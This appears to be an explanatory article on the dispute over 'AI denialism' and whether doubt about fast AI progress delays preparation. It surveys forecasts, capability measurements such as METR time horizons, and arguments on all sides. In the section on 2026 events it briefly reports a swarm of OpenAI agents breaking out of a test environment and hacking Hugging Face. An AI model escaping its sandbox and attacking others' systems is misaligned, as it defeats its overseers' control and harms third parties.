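# Public Denial of Rapid AI Progress and Its Effect on Preparation for Advanced AI

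## What is meant by denial, scepticism and preparation

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and people disagree about how well the public recognises this. Some writers say that much of the public refuses to believe it, which they call denial, and that this refusal is why society is failing to prepare for more powerful systems. Others answer that the doubts are reasonable, or that inflated predictions do more harm than doubt does. The dispute involves three factual questions: whether people expect slow progress, whether that expectation is wrong, and whether it changes what they do.

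### The quarrel over "AI denialism"

Late in 2025 Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who runs the company Unanimous AI, published "The rise of AI denialism" in Big Think. Rosenberg dated a turn in opinion to that summer, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-5 to mixed reviews. Pundits and influencers then spent months claiming that progress had hit a wall, that the AI boom was a financial bubble and that the systems produced "slop". Rosenberg argued that humans may soon lose their place as the cleverest beings on the planet, and that society has responded with denial, the first stage of grief. In a parallel article for business readers in VentureBeat, Rosenberg called the bubble story a "societal defense mechanism". Rosenberg ends both articles by warning that denial will not stop the change and will leave people less ready for its risks. The political scientist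 Yascha Mounk has also argued that disbelief delays preparation.

Rosenberg's best evidence concerns specialists. In a survey from late 2019 and early 2020, computer scientists gave a 75% chance that by 2033 AI would write simple working code, such as the Quicksort sorting routine that undergraduates learn. By 2025 GPT-5 had a perfect score on the problems from the world finals of a university programming contest, ahead of every human team. The experts had greatly underestimated the pace of progress. Rosenberg also believes that ordinary people doubt AI out of grief, but he cites no study to support this. People who found GPT-5 disappointing may simply have judged the product on its merits.

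Richard Stevens, a lawyer, replied in January 2026 with *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, in Mind Matters. Stevens is a fellow of the centre behind that site, which holds human exceptionalism to be an "enduring truth", so both sides had prior commitments. Stevens objected that Rosenberg had not named a single denier and had switched between two terms, denialism and denial. On the dictionary definitions Stevens assembled, denialism means rejecting established facts despite overwhelming proof, while denial is a broad human reaction to something unpleasant. Stevens argued that the switch "poisoned the well", because a reader who thinks the critics are grieving has no need to hear their reasons. Stevens did allow that real denialism was possible, as in the claim that "AI systems never improve".

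Stevens was right about the missing names, but prominent doubters are easy to find, and they don't all doubt the same thing. One of them, the linguist Emily Bender (2026), argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to no coherent set of technologies and has been a marketing device since 1956. A reader could accept that argument and still accept every published test result. Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have also made claims that conflict more directly with the evidence. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of an essay for MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued that poor security explained that summer's widely reported AI hacking incidents and that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. These claims are about particular events, and anyone can check them individually.

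"Capability denial" is the narrower and more useful term for what Rosenberg meant. It is the claim or belief that AI systems can do, or will soon do, much less than the evidence shows. The term is an accusation and reflects the judgment of whoever uses it. "Scepticism" means doubt about fast progress or large effects, whether or not the doubt turns out to be justified.

### Four claims that people run together

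"Slop" is a complaint about what AI produces now, "hit the wall" is a prediction about future models, and "bubble" is a judgement about money. Rosenberg treated them as a single mood, but they need different evidence, as does the claim, often made alongside them, that the dangers of AI are imaginary. Test results are evidence about whether today's systems are incapable, but judging whether progress is stalling requires repeating the same tests over time. Productivity and employment figures help show whether the economic effects will be small, and incidents and safety research help show whether the dangers are imaginary.

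Some people are sceptical only about AI's economic effects. A chemist at a drug company, for example, might use AI every day to pick candidate molecules, think the models are excellent, expect better ones next year and worry that somebody will use them to design a weapon. The same chemist might expect new medicines to arrive only a little faster, because patient trials and regulatory approval still take years. If finding the molecule takes two years out of ten, even instant discovery leaves eight. Engineers use the term Amdahl's law for this principle that the steps nobody can speed up limit the gain from speeding up the rest.

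Most of the evidence Rosenberg set against the bubble charge also fails to refute it. In VentureBeat, Rosenberg cited a Deloitte survey in which 85% of organisations had raised their AI investment in 2025 and 91% planned to raise it again, but heavy spending is to be expected in a bubble as well as in a sound boom. Rosenberg's other figure, from McKinsey, was that 20% of organisations already got tangible value from generative AI, which a sceptic could cite just as readily.

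Disliking AI is also different from doubting that it will advance quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects AI to become extremely powerful and dreads it for that reason. Rosenberg has warned about superintelligence for over a decade. A poll in which most people dislike or fear AI therefore doesn't measure how fast they think it will advance.

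### Hype, doom, denial and normalcy

In *VET*, Meredith Ringel Morris (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, sorts public talk about AI along three dimensions. Valence is how good or bad a speaker thinks AI is. Effectiveness is how well the speaker thinks it works, including how often it errs and how it compares with people. Trajectory is how fast the speaker expects change, which Morris considers separately for the technology, its adoption and its impact on society. One technical milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Morris defines as AI that can match or surpass human performance across nearly all tasks. Other writers require this only for most intellectual work, and forecasts vary with the definition.

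Four familiar narratives occupy different places on these dimensions:

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Morris's examples of hype include essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Morris uses Yudkowsky to represent doom. Morris classes *The AI Con*, by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, as denial, along with the views of the psychologist Gary Marcus. Bender and Hanna reject the idea that a computer could have anything like human intellect, whereas Marcus thinks the current technical approach will fail and would prefer systems that encode knowledge and logical rules explicitly. Normalcy is the position of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists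 whose essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to reach most people and raise productivity.

Morris thinks denial is wrong about how well the technology works, and cites AI's success at writing code, finding security flaws and solving long-open mathematical problems. Morris also finds denial contradictory, since the same people say that AI works badly and that firms will adopt it too quickly. That criticism seems weaker, because an employer can put staff out of work by replacing them with software that does the job worse.

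The framework does not show how many people hold each of the four positions, because Morris read prominent texts and did not count articles or interview readers. The same authors can also appear under more than one position. Morris cites one work by Narayanan and Kapoor among the arguments for denial and another as the model of normalcy. Still, Morris reaches a conclusion that Rosenberg missed. Normalcy, the most moderate position, may matter most for preparation, because people who find AI useful but expect change to take decades have no reason to hurry. Morris warns that they may have less time to adapt than they think.

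### How fast AI has been improving

Two measurements indicate how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. At the 50% rate, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about five hours for the leading model at the start of 2026 and about 12 hours for a successor released ten weeks after it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the horizon had risen to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks,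 with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The second measurement, the Remote Labor Index, is closer to ordinary paid work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation, with a median length of 11.5 hours for a professional, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The best AI agent passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% in November.

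People misread the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a human. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model works unattended for 27 hours, since models usually finish much faster than people do. It also does not mean that AI can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and compares the models to a capable newcomer rather than someone who knows the project. The models do worse when success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from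 its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

People can reasonably disagree about how much of the pace carries over to everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam still calls the real capabilities "impressive", so this is scepticism about pace rather than a claim that AI is useless. The growth rate in METR's measurements seems more reliable than the exact levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the uncertain estimates of human working time. The doubling time changed by less than 10%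 in every variation, but one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger human testers, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check. There is therefore a better case for doubting the figure of 27 hours than for doubting that measured horizons are rising steeply.

### What preparation is, and how denial might prevent it

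Preparation is action taken before advanced AI arrives, to reduce its harms or use its benefits. A government prepares by requiring developers to test their models and report accidents, or by working out how to support people who lose their jobs. Morris mentions proposals for a universal basic income, sovereign wealth funds and taxes on robots, but in early 2026 saw no public sign that the US government had serious near-term plans for any of them. An employer prepares by retraining staff and deciding which work a person must still check. A household may prepare by saving more or choosing a different course of study. Safety researchers prepare by building methods to test, monitor and control systems more capable than current ones.

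Preparation means changing something with later AI systems in mind, so a firm that buys a chatbot subscription has adopted AI but has not necessarily prepared for it. Expecting fast progress does not always lead people to prepare more. Morris worries that hype will push people into rash changes to their savings, education or careers, and someone who stops saving because they expect AGI to make everybody rich soon is less prepared than before. Preparing too early can also waste money and make the next warning less credible.

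Denial can leave a society unprepared only if each of four links holds: public statements shape what people expect, expectations affect how concerned they are, concern leads to demand for action, and that demand influences someone with the power to act. Any of these links can fail. A reader whom Altman convinces may expect AGI within a few years and be delighted rather than concerned, and a worried voter may care more about rents than about AI. Demand for action, or action itself, can also arise without the earlier links. Gebru and Bender think AI companies overstate what AI can do but still want to hold them responsible, and a minister can act on expert advice while the public pays no attention.

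No single kind of research covers the whole chain. Polls can measure what people expect, how worried they are and whether the two are correlated, but a correlation doesn't show which came first. Researchers judge whether an expectation was wrong by comparing dated forecasts with what later happened. They often also compare the public's forecasts with those of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. These comparisons don't measure behaviour. Studies of how people form expectations address the first link in the chain, because they can separate the effect of a pundit's statement from the effect of a person's own experience with a chatbot.

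The strongest causal evidence comes from information experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their later beliefs, preferences or plans. If the group that read about imminent AGI becomes more worried than the others, or more willing to support a law, the reading caused the difference. But researchers usually measure this with a questionnaire soon afterwards, rather than by tracking actions such as retraining workers. Studies of what followed a famous warning can cover real political and spending decisions, but nobody can observe the same months without the warning. Only laws, company budgets and household savings show directly what preparation took place, and they seldom show why. A government that did nothing may have disbelieved the forecasts, or believed them and had other priorities.

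## The argument that disbelief delays preparation

Writers who blame denial for poor preparation rarely lay out their reasoning step by step. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Preparing for advanced AI takes years.
2. People do not prepare for something they think is distant.
3. Advanced AI may arrive within the time that preparation takes.
4. Therefore, widespread disbelief leaves society unready.

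The third premise is only about what may happen, so a defender does not have to show that AGI is near. But the argument also assumes that the people who disbelieve are the ones whose actions matter for preparation, or that they can at least influence the people whose actions do.

The suspicion that people reject thinking machines because the idea upsets them is much older than this argument. In 1950, Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope they cannot. Turing thought this too weak to need refuting and suggested consoling the people who held it. He expected it to be strongest among intellectuals, because they prize the power of thought. He drew no conclusion about how this motive might affect preparation.

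### How long preparation takes

Lead times vary widely. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, opened it for signature in 1993 and brought it into force in 1997. An emergency can shorten lead times. Companies had Covid-19 vaccines ready within a year of the virus's appearance, but only because researchers had spent decades working on the underlying methods, before anybody knew when a pandemic would come.

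Institutions are slow as well. Mounk's *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* gives the example of medicine, where AI rivals skilled doctors at some diagnostic tasks but strict regulation and a well-connected profession have kept practice much the same. A sceptic could use the same example to argue that if hospitals take ten years to adopt AI, doctors have ten years to adjust. But slow adoption only helps with harms that depend on adoption, and an AI agent can break into the servers of a company that never bought any AI.

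People often put off preparing for advanced AI because nobody knows when it will arrive. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) responds with an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who prefers to wait should have a schedule of what to do and when, and that someone without one is just procrastinating.

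That seems fair, but it might still be sensible to leave much of the work until late. Yudkowsky himself thought that by then one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could have done with neural networks five years earlier. If the tools for building AI improve that quickly, the tools for making it safe may improve too, and some expensive safety experiments will become cheap.

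### Whether disbelief is what holds people back

The second premise has the most exceptions. People in their twenties pay into pensions, and householders insure against fires they don't expect. But people who do believe often do nothing. Mounk thinks AI is, if anything, underhyped, yet admits that he finds it hard to act on this. He isn't a programmer, he struggles to work out whom to talk to, and most articles in his magazine, Persuasion, have nothing to do with AI.

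Yudkowsky explains inaction without assuming disbelief. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. The students were afraid of looking panicky, and each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm gets people out because everyone knows the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could always argue about the signs.

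If that is right, public mockery of AI could delay preparation without changing anyone's mind, just by making people embarrassed to act first. A poll of private beliefs would not detect this effect.

The events of 2026 partly support Yudkowsky's argument. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026) recounts how a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The researcher Jacob Coxon later resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The socialist author Richard Seymour dismissed the danger as "100 percent bullshit" and a publicity game. But some politicians were evidently willing to act while people still disagreed about whether the danger was real. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would ban superintelligence, meaning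 AI much smarter than humans, and pause advanced research until new safety rules were in place.

In some settings, doubters are the ones who feel embarrassed. *The AI safety debate needs AI skeptics*, published in Tech Policy Press, is by an artist who works with AI's glitches and has watched people in policy discussions apologise for sounding sceptical. The artist thinks this deference lets exaggerated claims pass unexamined. If so, it could lead officials to prepare for the wrong things.

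### Whether AI may arrive first

Yudkowsky supported the third premise with examples from the history of technology. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. These two cases do not show how often experts are surprised, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. But experts who can't see how to do something tend to call it distant whether it is two years away or fifty, so their sense of difficulty is poor evidence about when it will happen.

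Yudkowsky had also questioned experts in person at a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive feat that they were confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading on which the best result was then between 50 and 60%. Within months a paper reported about 70%, so the prediction still held, but by a smaller margin.

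Answers to a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, which Yudkowsky also cites, similarly looked like guesswork. Some were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. Others were asked the same about every task, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years.

This is evidence of ignorance, and it counts equally against confident predictions that AGI is near and confident predictions that it is far. The premise still holds because it claims only a possibility. *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for Yudkowsky's book, relies on the same point. It notes that the heads of AI laboratories expect AI researchers better than humans within one to four years, and that policymakers don't know them to be wrong. Their expectation alone is a weak reason to believe the forecast,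 since they have products to sell. The steep rise in METR's time horizons is a better one. Anyone who thinks there is almost no chance of AGI arriving in the time it takes to put a treaty in place has to explain why that trend will stop, or why it is weak evidence about AGI.

### How doubt came to be called denial

The term "capabilities denial" dates from 2023, when a user of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed, gave GPT-4 the idea and asked it to write a post. *Capabilities Denial* says the deniers include experts on AI bias, who worry a great deal about AI but think the danger lies in its weaknesses. The post offers no data, but it recommends remedies borrowed from campaigns against climate and vaccine denial: exposing the deniers' tactics, stressing expert consensus, addressing the fears behind the denial and teaching critical thinking.

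One reader objected that the advice was bland public relations, and that the aim should be to give people an accurate idea of what AI can do now and might soon do. The user conceded that these remedies were less suited to alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, because there was no scientific consensus on it. Predictions have the same problem. Tests can show that someone is wrong about today's chatbots, but there is no settled science of what AI will do in 2035, so people who doubt a forecast are not denying established science.

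By 2025 contributors to the forum had suggested how denial might spread. They argued that people who dislike AI tend to think it is bad in every way, including at its job. Companies avoid using AI where customers would resent it, or use the cheapest model available, so the public seldom sees the best systems and keeps its low opinion. Voters who think AI is weak then put no pressure on politicians or developers, while investors and engineers know better and carry on. AI would advance almost as fast as before, with fewer safeguards. The contributors admitted that their evidence was thin. They had found no polling on the question, and their main example was Reddit users who dismissed real footage of Chinese humanoid robots as computer-generated.

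Mounk sorts his examples from the press into three genres. The first consists of articles that call AI incompetent. His extreme case is a New Yorker essay in which Jia Tolentino says she finds AI "gross" and admits that she has never used ChatGPT. Mounk concedes that chatbots still invent quotations when asked to find one, but thinks it absurd to dismiss everything else they can do because of that.

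The second genre is the claim that a chatbot is a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and two co-authors. Mounk answers that a machine that does weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world however it works. He adds that people may think by matching patterns too. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by calculating huge numbers of positions, whereas a language model picks the move that past games suggest, which is closer to a grandmaster's intuition. A programmer who works in AI replied in a comment on the essay that human learning goes well beyond repetition, and that the comparison is part of the hype.

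Writers in the third genre say that AI's economic impact will be small. Mounk points out that the internet transformed the economy even though the dot-com bubble burst, and that firms must reorganise before a major technology makes them more productive.

Only the first genre is plainly capability denial. People in the other two genres can accept every test result, and many in the third would explain the missing productivity gains as Mounk does. By counting all three as denial, Mounk makes denial look more widespread than his examples show.

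### Doubt as a political tool

In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018), who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered whether people might also promote doubt about superintelligence for political ends. Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public to achieve something else, though a single statement can do both. Baum took no side on whether the sceptics were right, and allowed that politicised doubt might do good if it prevented harmful regulation.

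The precedent was the tobacco industry's campaign of the 1950s. Cigarette companies only had to persuade officials and the public that the science was unsettled and that regulation should wait, not prove that smoking was safe. Other industries later used the same strategy on acid rain, global warming and the link between industrial chemicals and neurological disease. Baum thought the AI industry might do the same because large corporations could build superintelligence and would lose money if governments restricted it.

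Some AI researchers played down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation after early grand predictions had failed and funders had withdrawn. Britain's Science Research Council, for example, sharply cut its support for AI research after the critical Lighthill report of 1973.

In 2018 Baum found only hints of this. Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and the psychologist Steven Pinker had expressed doubts, and Baum considered Pinker's arguments poorly informed. But nobody was running advertising campaigns, and sceptics rarely attacked the scholars who disagreed with them. In a survey of 45 projects working towards AGI, only two dismissed concern about its risks.

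Baum nevertheless expected such a campaign to work well if anyone tried it. The experts on superintelligence are largely the people who would build it, which gives them a conflict of interest. Many computer scientists are sincere sceptics without industry funding, which makes them persuasive. The uncertainty is also hard to resolve, and some of the companies run the search engines and social networks where people get their news.

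Baum advised preparing early. Honest sceptics could turn down platforms that would use them as political tools, and researchers could work towards a consensus. People correcting a falsehood should put the true information first and not expect facts alone to change minds.

The comparison with tobacco and climate change is limited because forecasts of advanced AI lack similar evidence. Scientists could compare smokers with non-smokers, and climate projections rest on fairly simple physics. Nobody can run a comparable study on an AI system that does not exist yet, so it is much harder to tell an honest doubter from one with an agenda.

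The companies have also behaved differently. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recalls that cigarette executives met in December 1953 and decided to call for more research, whereas AI executives talk about the existential risk of their own products. Baum had anticipated this too, and compared it to "greenwashing", in which a polluter advertises its concern for the environment to improve its image. Today many people who say AI is overrated also want it regulated, the reverse of what happened with tobacco.

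### The dispute over the American left

In February 2026, the writer Dan Kagan-Kans applied the delay argument to the political left in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. He quoted descriptions of chatbots as machines that merely predict or rearrange words from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1. Kagan-Kans traced this view to Bender and compared it to the familiar argument that carbon dioxide is too scarce to affect the climate because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That argument overlooks how the gas absorbs heat. Similarly, predicting the next word sounds trivial, but doing it well across millions of cases may force a system to build some representation of the world.

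Kagan-Kans argued that people who think AI is fake or a bubble see no need to do more than expose it or wait for it to burst. In autumn 2025, N+1 predicted that AI's improvement would stall, weeks before Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released much more useful models. He feared that the left would leave others to decide how society handles job losses, basic income and treaties on superintelligence.

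Kagan-Kans's quotations show that the dismissive view was common in a few influential magazines, but not how many people on the left held it. He acknowledged that left-of-centre politicians took AI more seriously than the intellectuals did. His one statistical comparison was that 44% of Republican political consultants used AI daily for work, against 28% of Democratic ones, which is a measure of adoption and only weak evidence about preparation.

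The technology journalist Brian Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to local coalitions that had stopped data centres, and to support for AI laws in New York, Colorado and California. The actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 had demanded limits on AI and won wide public sympathy. Merchant gave left-liberal critics much of the credit.

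Both men could be right, because Kagan-Kans wanted the left to think about much more capable AI, while Merchant was counting victories over the AI that companies already sell. Merchant also said, in an interview the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2026, that he would not call AI useless and that there was little dispute that it could write code.

Catherine Bracy sided mostly with critics of the left, though her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups seeking AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she argued that it doesn't matter politically whether AGI is near, because AI is already reshaping society. But she thought campaigners could not offer a convincing vision of the future if they had "already conceded that the technology isn't important". She also thought the left relied too heavily on abstractions such as "surveillance capitalism",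 while the right talked about children, relationships and the dignity of work. If she is right, the delay argument overstates what people must believe, because they can support preparation without expecting AGI, provided they think AI matters.

Merchant (2026) found further evidence in the elections of November 2026. In *A generative election*, he counted 41 ballot measures on data centres, and all but one went against the data centres. He accepted that most voters cared more about the economy. Adam Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist, noted that AI and data centres came last of the five issues in an exit poll, at 23%, but Merchant still considered that figure high.

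Opposition to data centres may express a wider unease about AI. Silver (2026), in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, reported that about 70% of Americans opposed building them in their own communities, and thought this opposition expressed much of the public's uncertainty about AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* quotes a Vox headline to the same effect: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." Local votes against data centres show that people will act without settling how capable AI will become. But a ban meant to save water and electricity does not test AI models or support workers who lose their jobs. At most, enough such bans might slow AI and give others more time to prepare.

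What people disbelieve can also determine which measures they support. When Coxon's resignation frightened the public in September 2026, *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026) told readers that AI would not exterminate them and urged them to resist the companies' surveillance and automation instead. Someone persuaded by Merchant might back strong labour laws but see no need for a treaty on superintelligence. Phillips, in Jacobin, thought the left should also take the catastrophic risks seriously and wanted unions and state regulation to confront them together.

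### When a change of belief changes a decision

Suppose a preparation costs 1 unit, takes three years, and averts a loss of 20 units if advanced AI arrives after the preparation is finished. The expected benefit is 20 × *p* units, where *p* is the chance that the preparation averts the loss. Preparing is therefore worth the cost to anyone who believes *p* is greater than 5%.

| Believed chance of averting the loss | Expected benefit | Benefit minus cost | Worth doing? |
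|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | −0.6 | No |
| 5% | 1 | 0 | Break-even |
| 20% | 4 | +3 | Yes |
| 60% | 12 | +11 | Yes |

On these numbers, raising someone's estimate of the chance that AGI comes soon from 2% to 20% changes whether they should prepare. Raising it further to 60% only strengthens the case for preparing. A moderate sceptic who thinks AGI will probably not come soon should therefore still prepare, just as an optimist should, even if the two disagree for years.

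How probable superintelligence must be to justify preparing for it depends on the stakes. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. At 1%, preparation is worthwhile only if the loss it would avert is more than 100 times as large as the resources it uses. People who fear human extinction would put the loss far higher. One critic of the post rejected the 1% figure, arguing that superintelligence has only a very small chance of arriving in any particular decade.

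Competing uses for the money raise the probability threshold for funding AI preparation. On the same forum, a reply to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* disputed the claim that a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade was enough to justify current efforts. The reply said the answer also depended on the chance of its arriving later and on the likelihood and severity of other catastrophes. Suppose that spending the same unit on preventing pandemics would bring an expected benefit of 5. AI preparation is worth 4 at 20% and 12 at 60%, so the move from 20% to 60% now changes the decision. That move also matters for more expensive measures. A measure that costs 8 units and averts the same loss of 20 is worth funding only above 40%.

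Expecting advanced AI too soon can discourage preparation as much as expecting it too late. Someone who sees a 90% chance that it arrives within three years, and only a 4% chance that it arrives later, should not start a three-year preparation project, because the project would probably finish too late. That person needs something faster, such as an emergency pause.

Waiting can also be sensible. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of arriving in the fourth year from now. Somebody who delays the project by a year is unprotected in that year, for an expected loss of 2% of 20, or 0.4. But they may learn during the delay that the preparation is unnecessary and save the 1 unit. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of learning this exceeds 40%. People rarely learn anything that decisive in a year, and Yudkowsky's point about ambiguous signs is a reason not to expect it.

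Public disbelief therefore matters most when a measure needs people's consent or effort and they doubt AI progress too much to give it. Households decide for themselves whether to retrain or save, and a government can hardly introduce an expensive new benefit if voters think the problem is imaginary. Disbelief matters less when a minister can act on expert advice, or when people want the measure for another reason, as with worker protections that would be useful even if AI stopped improving.

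Public disbelief does not matter when the people in charge believe in AI's power and still oppose controls. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI and that whoever won AI would win (Merchant, 2026, *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*). In the same speech, he announced that AI's official name would be "Super Intelligence".

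## The argument that predictions of fast progress do harm

Trump's speech doesn't fit the delay argument well, because he believes in AI's power and concluded that America should race. Critics of the forecasters think that belief in fast progress also does harm. They make four objections: that predictions encourage a race to build AI, that false alarms damage credibility, that forecasts serve the people who make them, and that expecting superintelligence leads governments to prepare for the wrong thing. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, someone who thinks the forecasts are accurate would reject the false-alarm objection but could still worry that the forecasts will start a race.

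### Feeding the race

Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), argues that "doomers", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, sped up AI when they meant to slow it down. In his view, their claims that chatbots would soon change the world gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that national survival depended on the technology. His example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that operate without a human in the loop. Hegseth turned to OpenAI, and Altman signed a contract that Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes.

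Marcus hedges the causal claim with "perhaps in part" and quotes no official who said a forecast had changed their mind. The claim requires that officials heard the forecasts, believed them, and wanted AI more because of them. The Hegseth dispute is weak evidence of that, because a defense secretary can want present-day AI for surveillance and drones without expecting AGI. Trump's remark that whoever won AI would win fits Marcus's account better, but it doesn't show where Trump got the idea.

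Governments have also raced to develop AI without being prompted by warnings of extinction. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on it, hoping for new military capabilities and fearing that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed by its own standards, but its funding shows that optimistic predictions can attract public money long before there are results.

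The evidence about the companies is better. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one man's recollection, but Altman co-founded OpenAI and was in a position to know. The AI Now Institute goes further and says that the people most vocal about existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone. It cites an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explained his fears, but the interview contains no evidence of how much those people sped up the industry.

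Forecasts of fast AI progress could plausibly speed it up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares AGI forecasts to Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Moore's Law began as an observation, but chip makers then planned their products around it, since any firm that fell behind would lose to its rivals. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of AGI could attract money and talent in the same way. They could also help safety researchers and regulators to coordinate, and a forecast of slow progress could make everyone complacent. The review doesn't estimate which of these effects is largest.

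*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a partial reply. They argue that talk of a race between the United States and China had not stopped regulation, since American state legislatures considered 700 AI bills in 2024 alone. They add that a country that deploys unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself, so it gains little from lax rules. Countries raced to develop nuclear weapons but not nuclear power. However, the essay explicitly excludes military AI, the kind Hegseth wanted.

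The best reply is that keeping quiet would not have hidden the technology, because companies advertise their products and officials can try them. Marcus's argument also depends on the forecasts having been inflated, and his evidence for that now looks weak. In a passage he drafted in the summer of 2025, he complained that language models failed at telling the time and counting letters. He saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in menial work, "like autocomplete for coding". Models have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and reached a time horizon of 27 hours. A government that wants such systems is responding at least partly to what they can do.

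Marcus thinks that even ten or twenty years would not be long to prepare, so he accepts the delay argument's premise that preparation takes a long time. He disagrees with people who say that there are only two or three years.

### The cost of false alarms

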